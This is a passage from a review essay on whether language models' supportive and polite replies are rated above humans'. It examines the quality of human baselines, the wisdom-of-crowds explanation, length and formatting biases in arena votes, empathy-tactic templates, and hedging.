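Time probably explains part of the gap on the medical forum, where physicians answer strangers for free and have good reason to be brief. In a study by Ruben and colleagues, trained coders scored each reply for 13 features on a three-point scale, without knowing whether a physician or ChatGPT had written it. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, with physicians scoring 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11.

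The gap is smaller when the human writers have more relevant backgrounds, but it doesn't disappear. Gueorguieva and colleagues used the freelance marketplace Upwork to hire people with a background in psychology, who answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Evaluators gave these replies 3.71 for empathy, and gave those from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 between 4.14 and 4.20. The standardised differences, 0.37 to 0.45, are well below the average in Howcroft and colleagues' review, although the tasks and calculations differ too much for an exact comparison.

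The evidence on paying people to do better comes from a different task. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people tried to persuade others during a quiz. The researchers paid 50 bonuses of £10 to the most persuasive, but the models were still more persuasive than the people. However, a chance of winning £10 is a modest incentive, and persuading someone may not take the same skills as comforting them.

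Each kind of writer supports a different conclusion.

| Human writers | Their situation | What a model's win supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Hawkins' participants | Online workers on $15 an hour, speaking for invented characters | Evaluators prefer the model's remarks to a paid stranger's |
| Physicians in the 2023 forum study | Unpaid, often hurried, no medical records | The model sounds kinder than a volunteer physician's quick reply |
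| Freelancers hired by Gueorguieva and colleagues | Background in psychology, no tie to the person | The model sounds kinder than a commissioned reply |
| Volunteers recruited by Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Trained for telephone calls, replying once in writing | The model writes a more appealing single message than people trained to talk |
| Clinicians answering their own patients | Knew the patients' history, routine work | The model's message sounds kinder than a clinician's routine one |

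None of these comparisons shows that a model's reply is better than a friend's. A friend knows what happened last time, can mention it, and will still be there next week. A friend's message might well still lose a blind comparison. "Is this like March again?" may mean a lot to the person who receives it, but an evaluator who knows nothing about March would see only a short, odd question.

Some critics think these weaknesses spoil the whole line of research. The psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in the *Guardian* that the contests are rigged because they make people perform a lifeless version of a human task, without faces, voices or relationships. Inzlicht and Cameron, in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, reply that thousands of people seek help from strangers on forums like r/AskDocs. They add that artificial experiments are useful because they isolate one ability at a time. They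 concede that overwork may have made the physicians seem unkind, but argue that overwork is part of how people actually give care. Inzlicht, who co-wrote both the crisis-line study and Ong and colleagues' review, has a stake in the dispute.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. For someone deciding whether to post on a forum or ask a chatbot, the hurried physician is the right comparison, because the forum offers hurried replies. Inzlicht and Cameron are right about that case. But a study of what people are capable of needs writers who have time, motivation and some knowledge of the person they are answering, so Crockett's complaint has force there. Even the crisis-line study relied on five telephone volunteers, so the phrase "expert humans" in its title is an overstatement.

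### Is a model's reply an average of many people's?

Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, raises a different problem with the human side of the comparison. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), he argues that models do well for the same reason that crowds make good guesses. He illustrates this in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* with Francis Galton's example from 1906, in which hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guessed an animal's weight. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close. A model trained on many people's writing may similarly wear off "the sharp edges of individual human responses". Comparing its reply with one person's would then be like comparing Galton's average with one visitor's guess.

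The statistics behind the analogy are simple. Suppose that everyone's guess contains a shared bias *b* and an individual error with variance σ². The expected squared error is then:

- for one person, b² + σ²;
- for the average of *n* independent people, b² + σ²/n.

Averaging over 100 people shrinks the individual part to a hundredth of its size but leaves the shared bias. For supportive messages, averaging therefore helps if some people are too blunt and others gush, because the middle suits most readers, but not if nearly everyone gives unwanted advice.

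The argument needs testing, because a model doesn't literally average sentences. If the argument is right, models' replies should resemble one another more than people's do. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that they do, both in length and in how they combine ingredients such as paraphrase, advice and personal stories. Across replies to 1,000 posts, the standard deviation in length was 8 words for GPT-4o and 99 for Reddit users. In Zhao and Hawkins' study, models also varied less than people when choosing among eight phrases. But any writer with a fixed style would produce uniform replies, so these findings don't show where the style comes from.

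In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, the ingredients had nearly the same order of popularity in the models' replies as in the freelancers', with correlations of at least 0.94. But the models exaggerated the freelancers' habits. About 91% of the freelancers' replies paraphrased the person's problem, compared with 97% to 100% of the models'. Around 17% of the freelancers' replies included a personal experience, and none of the models' did. This looks more like a majority vote than an average, because common ingredients become nearly universal and rare ones disappear.

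But which replies win depends on who votes. In a second study, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked at highly rated replies from ordinary Reddit users, and 68% of those shared a personal experience. If such users had voted on the models' replies, those replies would have included personal stories. The models' replies differ from average human support, perhaps because developers discouraged models from inventing a past, as Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest, or because the models imitate people with counselling habits more than the general public.

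The most direct prediction is that people who pool their efforts should catch up with the model. A task with right answers provides some evidence for this. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (2025) reports that language models beat most individuals, including most academic experts, at predicting how answers to personality questions correlate. But the median of the experts' predictions beat the general-purpose models. The Hannover advice centre, where colleagues discussed every draft, may be another case of a group beating a model, though the model was only GPT-3.5.

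For empathic replies, the test would be to have several people write replies, then combine them or keep the best one. As a rough estimate, if the quality of human replies follows a bell curve, the better of two random replies is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above. These figures almost match the two syntheses' effect sizes. A model's advantage may therefore be no larger than the benefit of asking two or three people and keeping the best reply, provided that whoever chooses shares the evaluators' taste.

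In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 still beat the human writers when the researchers selected the top five out of ten. This counts somewhat against the argument, but they selected writers rather than individual replies, and from a small pool. Thornton's idea also isn't new, and it has little support. *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2024) had already noted how little evidence directly compared models with samples of people.

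Another possible explanation is that developers train chatbots on people's choices, which prepares them for what a preference study measures. Averaging human text would not by itself have that effect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing a model before and after this training. If the advantage appeared only afterwards, averaging would explain less of it.

Someone who defends the source effect, the difference in judgement caused by who or what actually wrote the text, can accept Thornton's account entirely. A person who posts about a bereavement gets replies from individuals, not a joint answer from a committee. If the model's reply is better because it distils many people's writing, it is still the better reply, just as Galton's average is no worse an estimate of the weight for having come from farmers and butchers. Thornton's argument mainly limits claims about ability,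 because a win over individuals doesn't show that a model has a capacity for comforting people that humanity as a whole lacks. He presents his account as a "mundane mechanism" that gives no reason to think of models as superhuman.

### Standards for a human baseline

Researchers who test models on other tasks have faced the same difficulties. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes three principles for comparing people with machines. Researchers should consider how the two differ, for instance in memory and fatigue, so that neither gets an unintended advantage. They should give both the same or closely matched tasks. They should also follow normal practice in psychology, including pilot studies, suitable recruitment and reports of how much people vary.

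Studies of supportive replies often don't give people and models the same conditions. Gueorguieva and colleagues asked the models to stay within 150 words but set no length for the freelancers. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit, averaging 234 words, the same as the freelancers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues had each person write ten compassionate messages, which is tiring for a human but makes no difference to GPT-4. If the researchers recorded the order in which people wrote the messages, they could check whether the later ones were worse.

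*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, or to explain why there is no baseline. In studies of politeness, the same details would help readers tell whether the "human" responses came from hurried physicians or paid freelancers.

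Reports often omit such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 tests of models that answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and just one of those gave the time limit people worked under. The studies of empathic and polite replies generally do better, since most at least describe who the writers were.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, recommend comparing models with the full range of human responses instead of a single figure. They had 117 people answer questions from nine existing tests and found that people agreed with the official answers only 70% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Participants gave one remark an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, although the test's official label was "unsupportive".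 Ying and colleagues are concerned with whether models think like people, not whether their replies are better. But their advice also suits preference studies, because a 66% win rate could mean that models narrowly beat almost every writer, or that they easily beat most writers and lose to a talented minority. It is hard to tell which from Zhao and Hawkins' data, because their 624 head-to-head choices average four for each of the 156 people who wrote replies, too few to separate a writer's skill from chance.

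## Do evaluators simply prefer longer and better-presented responses?

In the example from Zhao and Hawkins' experiment, the model's reply to Jenny had 26 words and the person's had 12. Evaluators who preferred the model's reply may have done so just because it was longer. A longer reply can include more content, such as a second suggestion. It also seems to have taken more effort, especially next to a hurried physician's two lines. And it is more likely to include something apt. If each sentence has a one-in-five chance of striking the evaluator as exactly right, a three-sentence reply has about a one-in-two chance of containing at least one such sentence. But extra sentences can also strike the evaluator as wrong, so length may not always help.

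In practice, it is hard to tell whether evaluators prefer a longer answer for its useful extra content, which is a mediator, or because it merely looks like more effort, which is a confound. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 26,804 blind choices by clinicians between medical answers from 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The clinicians tended to prefer the longer answer. For 5,168 of the choices, the paper also measures how well different features predicted the winner, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59.

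The second group, which Elhassan and colleagues call "surface" features, includes completeness. In medicine, completeness is more than a surface quality, because an answer that omits a warning sign can harm a patient. The two groups overlap heavily, since all the features together scored only 0.73. Clinicians usually preferred answers that were safer, more complete and longer, but these data can't show which of those qualities they were responding to.

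### How style control works

Style control is the most common attempt to separate length from quality. It comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis of votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, wanted to know why some small models ranked so high. It added measured features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

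P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

- σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns log-odds back into a probability.
- β_A and β_B are the two models' scores. They now describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same measured style.
- Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of lists.
- Each γ is a style coefficient. It gives the rise in the log-odds of winning when *z* goes up by one unit and everything else in the formula stays the same.

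For length, LMSYS starts from a relative difference:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The two replies to Jenny differ by 0.37, as would answers of 520 and 240 words. LMSYS then rescales the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the coefficients for different features comparable.

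A computer chooses the scores and style coefficients together to best fit the votes. It can partly separate their effects because the same model writes a longer answer than its opponent in some contests and a shorter one in others.

LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% higher odds of winning (exp(0.249) ≈ 1.28). Between two equally strong models, that would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were smaller, at 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

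Adjusting the rankings for length and formatting lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. Other arenas have adopted this adjustment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a version that also accounts for how long an answer takes to load.

Adjusting for style can also remove the effect of quality. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make its answer both longer and more likely to be right.

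### Emoji and a cheerful tone

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emoji and tone, which are more closely related to politeness. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, including "positive" (friendly and supportive) and "very positive" (highly enthusiastic or encouraging).

| Feature | Coefficient |
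|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |

Voters favoured a warm tone, and emoji made almost no difference. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

The coefficients for tone are much smaller than the one for length, but they are measured per standard deviation, so a rare tone gets a small coefficient even if it matters a lot when it occurs. In the raw results, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which looks like a much larger effect. But that figure is unadjusted, and the very positive answers may also have been longer or come from better models.

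Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users asked the chatbot to insult them, so a polite reply would not have done what they wanted.

### What 137,293 French votes add

The largest recent analysis looks at more features of the writing itself. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Their fullest regression covers 127,092 of the votes and 116 models, and includes length, formatting, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. These are the changes in the odds of winning for an answer one standard deviation higher than its rival on each feature:

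| Feature | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |
| Headings | +6.8% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) |

The researchers measured vocabulary variety as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words. This measure hardly depends on an answer's length, unlike a simple count of distinct words.

The length figure here is not comparable with the one from the 2024 analysis, although length seems to matter much less here. Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in length instead of the relative one. They also included a second vocabulary measure, the share of different words in the whole answer, which falls automatically as a text gets longer, so the regression splits the association with length between two overlapping features. The length coefficient shrank substantially when they added the language measures,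 so 8.3% probably understates how strongly length was associated with winning.

The estimate for bold text has the same problem. It was 27% when bold text was analyzed alone, 19% when other formatting was included and 11% in the full regression. No single number is the effect of bold text, because each estimate depends on which other variables are included.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the arena's public ranking, which uses a simpler adjustment, GPT-5.3 went from 47th to 1st. GPT-5.3 is a strong model, so its rise might suggest that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing the rankings with seven outside tests of ability in areas such as science, mathematics and programming.

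The adjusted rankings matched the models' test results no better than the raw ranking did. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises performance on many tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered it to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven tests, and the full adjustment on six. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-5.3 was missing from the comparison with the Epoch index. Still, if length and formatting only misled voters, removing their influence should have brought the ranking closer to the models' abilities. The result fits better with the idea that capable models also tend to present their answers well.

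However, tests of mathematics and programming are a poor standard for politeness, because an adjustment could help identify the kindest reply without helping identify the model that is best at mathematics.

### Reversing which response is longer

Regression can only use the differences that happen to occur. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead varied length deliberately. They varied the instructions to have Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. Practising lawyers compared the responses in pairs and chose the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time.

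But the higher-quality text was also the longer one in 99.3% of these pairs. To measure the effect of length, the researchers kept the excellent text and had the model write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent text had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target was about 1,400 words, so that the weaker text would now be longer by roughly the same amount. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs.

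| Excellent text compared with | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both together | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The lawyers went from clearly favouring the excellent text to slightly favouring its rival. Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length by assuming that being longer helps the excellent text as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. Under these assumptions, length accounts for half of the drop, or 13.3 percentage points. That leaves the excellent text with a 7.0-point advantage, which implies a win rate of 57% at equal length. By this estimate, length accounts for about two-thirds of the original lead over 50%, though the share could be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

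Yang and colleagues caution that this does not isolate a bias towards length. A model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may add useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer the new version. Rewriting may also have changed the quality in other ways. The experiment shows that the lawyers' preference depended heavily on whatever came with the extra words, which could have been substance or padding.

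The size of the difference in length mattered little. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-quality text 64% of the time when the two texts were closest in length and 66% when they were furthest apart. The lawyers may have responded to which text was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

Another experiment suggests that padding does not easily impress people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. People compared 100 pairs of answers for each feature. Averaged across the five, their choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12). This average gives no sign that people generally prefer showy writing, though it could hide a preference for length alone. Perhaps longer answers win mainly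 when the extra words contain something useful, as they may have in the lawyers' case.

### When length made no difference

The clearest evidence against a simple preference for longer replies comes from people who rated replies to their own messages. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) asked 109 employees of a large technology company to talk to a chatbot about real tasks and problems, then rate the empathy of each reply. Each person used one of four chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. Across 695 conversations, longer replies did not get significantly higher or lower ratings, either in the analysis of single replies or in that of whole conversations.

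Llama 2's replies averaged 1,827 characters and GPT-3.5's averaged 651, yet their empathy ratings did not differ significantly. A version of GPT-4 instructed to be empathic scored higher than the others. A single poor reply lowered a conversation's rating by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale.

Evaluators can dislike a response for being too long. One participant told the chatbot that they were worried about making progress on several projects, and it gave seven suggestions, which the participant called "kind of overwhelming". The chatbot apologised and offered three more, which the participant rated as poor.

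The study contradicts the arena results less directly than it might seem to. Participants never saw two replies side by side, so a short reply did not look thin next to a longer one. They rated empathy rather than overall preference, and most ratings were already high, so longer replies could not score much higher. The chatbots were also old, mostly from 2023. But people who ask for support usually see one reply at a time, as these participants did, so length may matter less to them than forced choices between replies suggest.

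### How much of the 66% could length explain?

Zhao and Hawkins' papers don't give average lengths, so this calculation is only an illustration. A win rate of 66% means odds of 1.94 to 1. Suppose the models' replies were one standard deviation longer than people's, and that this raised the odds by 8.3%, as in the French study. Without that effect, the odds would be 1.79 to 1 (1.94 divided by 1.083), a win rate of about 64%. Length would have to raise the odds by 94% to account for the whole preference, which would take a difference of more than eight standard deviations at the French study's rate.

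The French study also gives separate figures for shorter and longer answers, and the one for shorter answers may be more relevant here.

| Assumed effect of length | Change in odds | What remains of the 66% |
|---|---|---|
| French votes, full regression | +8.3% | 64% |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | +28% | 60% |
| French votes, shorter answers only | +45% | 57% |
| Needed to remove the preference | +94% | 50% |

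If length instead accounted for two-thirds of the lead over 50%, as Yang and colleagues estimate for the lawyers, evaluators would still prefer the models' responses between 55% and 56% of the time. Length could therefore explain from about a tenth to most of the models' lead, depending on which study's estimate is used.

These figures are hard to apply to a remark about a poem. The typical French answer had 691 tokens, about 25 times the number of words in the model's reply to Jenny. Extra length was much more strongly associated with winning among the shorter answers (45%) than among the longer ones (6.3%), and even the shorter ones usually ran to several paragraphs. The association could be stronger still for one-sentence feedback, because a few extra words can add advice to a verdict.

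Much of what the arenas measure doesn't occur in such feedback. Karen's spoken feedback has no bold text or headings. The French measure of vocabulary needs at least 50 words, so it can't be applied to a 26-word reply. Arena voters also judge answers to their own questions, usually with a practical purpose, and every answer comes from a model.

Evidence on short texts is scarce. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the time, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The two replies to Jenny also differ by 14 words. But the judges in that study were language models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compared human and model judgements in several languages, found that models favour length more than people do on average. It also found that people's preference for length varied by language.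 The preference was strongest in Hindi, where people asked which response was more relevant chose the longer one 86% of the time. A figure from French or English votes may therefore not hold for other languages.

### Ways to remove length, and what else they remove

Researchers have several ways to stop length from deciding a comparison. Each also takes away something else.

| Remedy | What it removes besides length |
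|---|---|
| Ask the model to be brief | Whatever the model drops first, such as reassurance or detail |
| Compare only replies of similar length | The most typical replies, if one source usually writes more |
| Cut the longer reply short | Its ending |
| Rewrite replies to the same length | Part of the original writer's style, and sometimes content |
| Adjust by regression | Any quality that rises and falls with length |

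The simplest way to control for length is to ask the model to be brief, as Zhao and Hawkins did. But the model may not comply. If it does, the experiment tests how it writes under a restriction that ordinary users seldom impose, and the person may be the only one writing in their natural style.

Matching doesn't alter the replies, but it can leave very few to compare. In Yang and colleagues' original pairs, the weaker text was longer less than 1% of the time. If models usually write more than people, matching would compare the shortest model replies with the longest human ones, and the result would be weak evidence about either group as a whole.

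Cutting the longer reply works especially badly for polite feedback. Models often put a compliment first and the criticism last, as in the reply to Jenny. If that reply were cut to 12 words, it would keep the praise but lose the remarks about rhythm and flow. An evaluator would see a kinder and less honest reply than the one the model wrote.

Rewriting responses gives researchers more control, but changing length alone is difficult. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o expands a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise to 41 words. The longer version adds jogging, cycling and a recommended 30 minutes a day, along with stiff phrases such as "muscular fortification". Evaluators may reject it because they dislike the jargon or prefer it because they want the practical detail.

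One side effect of having a model rewrite an answer is that the new version carries traces of the model's style. To reduce this effect, the researchers had the model lengthen an answer, then rewrite the long version back into a plain one, and compared the two rewrites, since both carried those traces. This works well when a model wrote the original, but a person's reply would no longer be entirely their own once a model rewrote it.

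Regression doesn't require changing the replies, so it suits studies that are already finished. But the lengths of human and model replies need to overlap somewhat. If nearly every model reply is longer than nearly every human one, the result at equal length has to be extrapolated. Analysts also usually assume that each extra unit of length adds the same amount to the log-odds of a reply being preferred, which would be wrong if evaluators mainly notice which reply is longer, not by how much.

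*Skewed Score* (2025) describes a version for smaller studies that estimates an average preference for length and lets each evaluator differ from it. Zhao and Hawkins could apply this to their 624 choices between a person's reply and a model's. The estimates for individual evaluators would be rough, because each made only four choices. But the average would show whether evaluators tended to choose the longer reply, and how much of the models' lead remained after accounting for length.

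## Do fluent wording, hedging and validation read as care?

Length can't explain every preference for a model's reply. In the first of two studies by Gueorguieva and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B's replies averaged 147 words and Qwen2.5's 166, while the freelancers' averaged 234. Evaluators still found the models' replies more empathic, so something in their content or wording must have made up for their shorter length.

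Researchers have suggested several reasons why people may read models' replies as caring. Models may combine supportive remarks in a way that people like, their hedges may sound considerate, or people may take the detail and polish of their replies as signs of effort. Studies link supportive remarks to higher ratings fairly directly, but the evidence on hedging is conflicting, and the evidence on effort is mostly indirect.

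### Ten tactics for showing empathy

Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted the contents of supportive replies into ten "tactics". The examples below are invented replies to someone who has failed a driving test. The letters are the codes for the seven tactics most relevant to what follows.

| Tactic | Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "You practised for months, and one mistake ended it." |
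| Validation | V | "Anyone would be upset." |
| Empowerment | E | "You're going to get there." |
| Advice | A | "Book another test soon." |
| Information | I | "You can rebook online." |
| Reappraisal | R | "One bad morning doesn't make you a bad driver." |
| Self-disclosure | | "I failed mine twice." |
| Assistance | | "I can take you out to practise." |
| Questioning | | "How do you feel about it now?" |

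Three raters developed the list while reading replies, then marked 100 replies phrase by phrase. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One rater labelled the rest of the first study's 593 replies. A language model labelled the almost 4,000 replies in the second study.

In the first study, replies contained between five and six different tactics on average, whoever wrote them. But the models chose the same few almost every time. All three validated the person's feelings in at least 90% of their replies, and none asked a question in more than 11%. The averages also work out to more tactics per 100 words for the models (between 6.6 and 7.1) than for the freelancers (about 5.2), which may be why the shorter replies did so well.

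### The sequence written as a pattern

Models also tended to use the tactics in the same order. To show this, Gueorguieva and colleagues turned each reply into a string of letters, counting several pieces of advice in a row as a single A. They then looked for patterns that fitted as many replies as possible, using regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search text. The opening of the pattern is:

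`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

It reads from left to right:

- `^` marks the start of the reply.
- `X?` allows one emotional expression, which the writer can leave out.
- `[PV]+` requires at least one paraphrase or validation, and allows any number of them in any order.
- `[XE]?` allows one emotional expression or one empowering remark.
- `[AIP]+` requires at least one piece of advice, information or further paraphrase.

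The first three examples in the table followed by "Book another test soon" become XPVA, which fits the pattern. A friend's reply that starts with "I failed mine twice" doesn't fit, because the pattern can't start with self-disclosure.

The full template adds `[VXER]+[AIP]+` twice, so the reply alternates between encouragement and guidance. A shorter reply also matches if an earlier part of the template covers all of it.

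| Writers | Fit the opening | Fit the full template |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers with a background in psychology | 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 | 88–92% | 83–90% |
| Reddit users | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B | 62–88% | 60–83% |

When a model's reply fitted the full template, the template covered between 81% and 92% of the reply on average. The last two rows are the better test because Gueorguieva and colleagues built the template from the first study's data and applied it unchanged to the second.

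The template is looser than "paraphrase, validate, advise" suggests. A second paraphrase can replace the advice, and GPT-4o gave advice in only 55% of its replies, although 72% matched the template's opening. The gap between people and models may partly reflect the method, because the researchers were looking for the models' usual sequence. A search for patterns in the human replies might have found more regularity.

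The freelancers were also instructed to write as a close friend of the person, while the models were instructed to write as a "peer supporter", a role with its own conventions. However, some freelancers may have secretly used AI, which would make the difference between human and model replies look smaller than it is.

### Does the template cause the higher ratings?

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template is one reason for the models' success. Their results show only that the models used the template more than the freelancers did and also got higher ratings. Any other difference between the two groups, such as tidier prose, could explain the ratings equally well. The researchers call their study descriptive and say they did not design it to find the most effective template.

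A stronger test would compare the empathy scores of the freelancers' replies that fit the template with the scores of those that don't. Gueorguieva and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their data would make it easy, since every reply had at least four ratings. About 86% of the three models' replies fit the template, compared with 40% of the freelancers', and the models scored about 0.46 points higher for empathy on a five-point scale. If the template alone produced that gap, replies that fit it would have to score about one point higher than replies that don't (the 0.46-point gap divided by the 0.46 difference in shares). The freelancers' replies that fit should then average about 4.3, and their other replies about 3.3.

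The Reddit comments in the second study give some reason for doubt. Each was the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words on its post, so readers evidently liked it, yet only 6% fit the template. Readers can upvote a comment for its wit or because it came early, as well as for its empathy, but the comments show that a supportive reply can be popular without the template.

### What coders found in the physicians' and ChatGPT's replies

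Ruben and colleagues come closer to connecting particular kinds of wording with ratings. Their coders, who found the physicians' forum replies so much more hurried than ChatGPT's, also scored each reply from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present) on features such as these:

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised or active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
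| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Step-by-step structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |

ChatGPT's replies contained more validation and praise and were slightly less directive. But the two sources differed about twice as much in attentiveness and organisation as in validation, and praise was rare from both.

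One question shows the contrast in style. A 28-year-old awaiting tests for a narrowed aorta had read that people who aren't treated as infants live to 35 on average. ChatGPT acknowledged the fear, writing "It is understandable that you are feeling anxious", and explained the condition, but never addressed the figure of 35. The physician wrote "YOU are not a statistic", then gave the patient a reason to be less afraid by explaining that the figure came from people who never get treated. The paper doesn't give the ratings for these two replies.

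Ruben and colleagues then grouped features that tended to occur together and tested which groups predicted participants' empathy ratings, analyzing ChatGPT's and the physicians' replies separately. In both analyses, replies with more "relationship-oriented" features, such as validation, reassurance, active listening and praise, got higher ratings. General differences between ChatGPT and physicians can't explain either result, because each analysis compares replies from only one source.

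This is the best evidence that validation and similar remarks raise ratings, though it is still a correlation. Validation was one of several features in its group, so the analysis doesn't isolate its effect. Longer replies also have more room for every feature. All the groups of features together explained only 22% of the variation in ratings for ChatGPT, compared with 62% for the physicians.

The appeal of such phrases may also wear off. Ruben and colleagues think that participants may have liked the phrases partly because physicians rarely use them, and that the gap could narrow as they become common. Gueorguieva and colleagues similarly expect people to notice the template after several conversations. Each of Ruben and colleagues' participants read only one reply, so their study could not show whether the appeal fades with repetition.

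### Doubt and softening

Hedges are harder to study because the same words can express either doubt or politeness. Suppose Karen tells Jenny, "I'm not sure the last verse works." If Karen is undecided, Jenny could ask someone else, but if Karen is certain that the verse fails and is saying so gently, Jenny should rewrite it. In an account of an experiment on spoken advice, *Teaching robots linguistic hedges and discourse markers* (Steele, 2014) quotes Susan Fussell, a communication researcher at Cornell University, as saying that "people use these strategies even when they know exactly", because it sounds more polite.

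The hedges in Zhao and Hawkins' experiment mostly soften what Karen says about the poem. The scenario states how many hearts she gives it and that she knows a lot about poems, so an evaluator has little reason to think she is unsure. But most research on hedging by language models concerns doubt about facts.

### When hedges report doubt

The best-known evidence that people dislike hedged answers comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Five models from 2023 or earlier, including Llama 2 13B, wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". One group of online workers rated the answers' quality, another looked for errors, and a third rated their assertiveness.

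More assertive answers got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. The workers also found fewer factual errors in them, but the researchers found more when they checked a sample themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which workers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

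Confident wording seems to have made the workers less suspicious. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses such judgements to measure accuracy.

The instruction to be cautious changed much more than the wording, so it doesn't follow that people dislike hedges as such. It required the model to write as if unfamiliar with the topic, and it raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers. The table leaves out refusals, but some of the remaining answers weren't much help either. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain regular gin. A reader who wanted a recipe would mark this answer down however politely the model phrased it.

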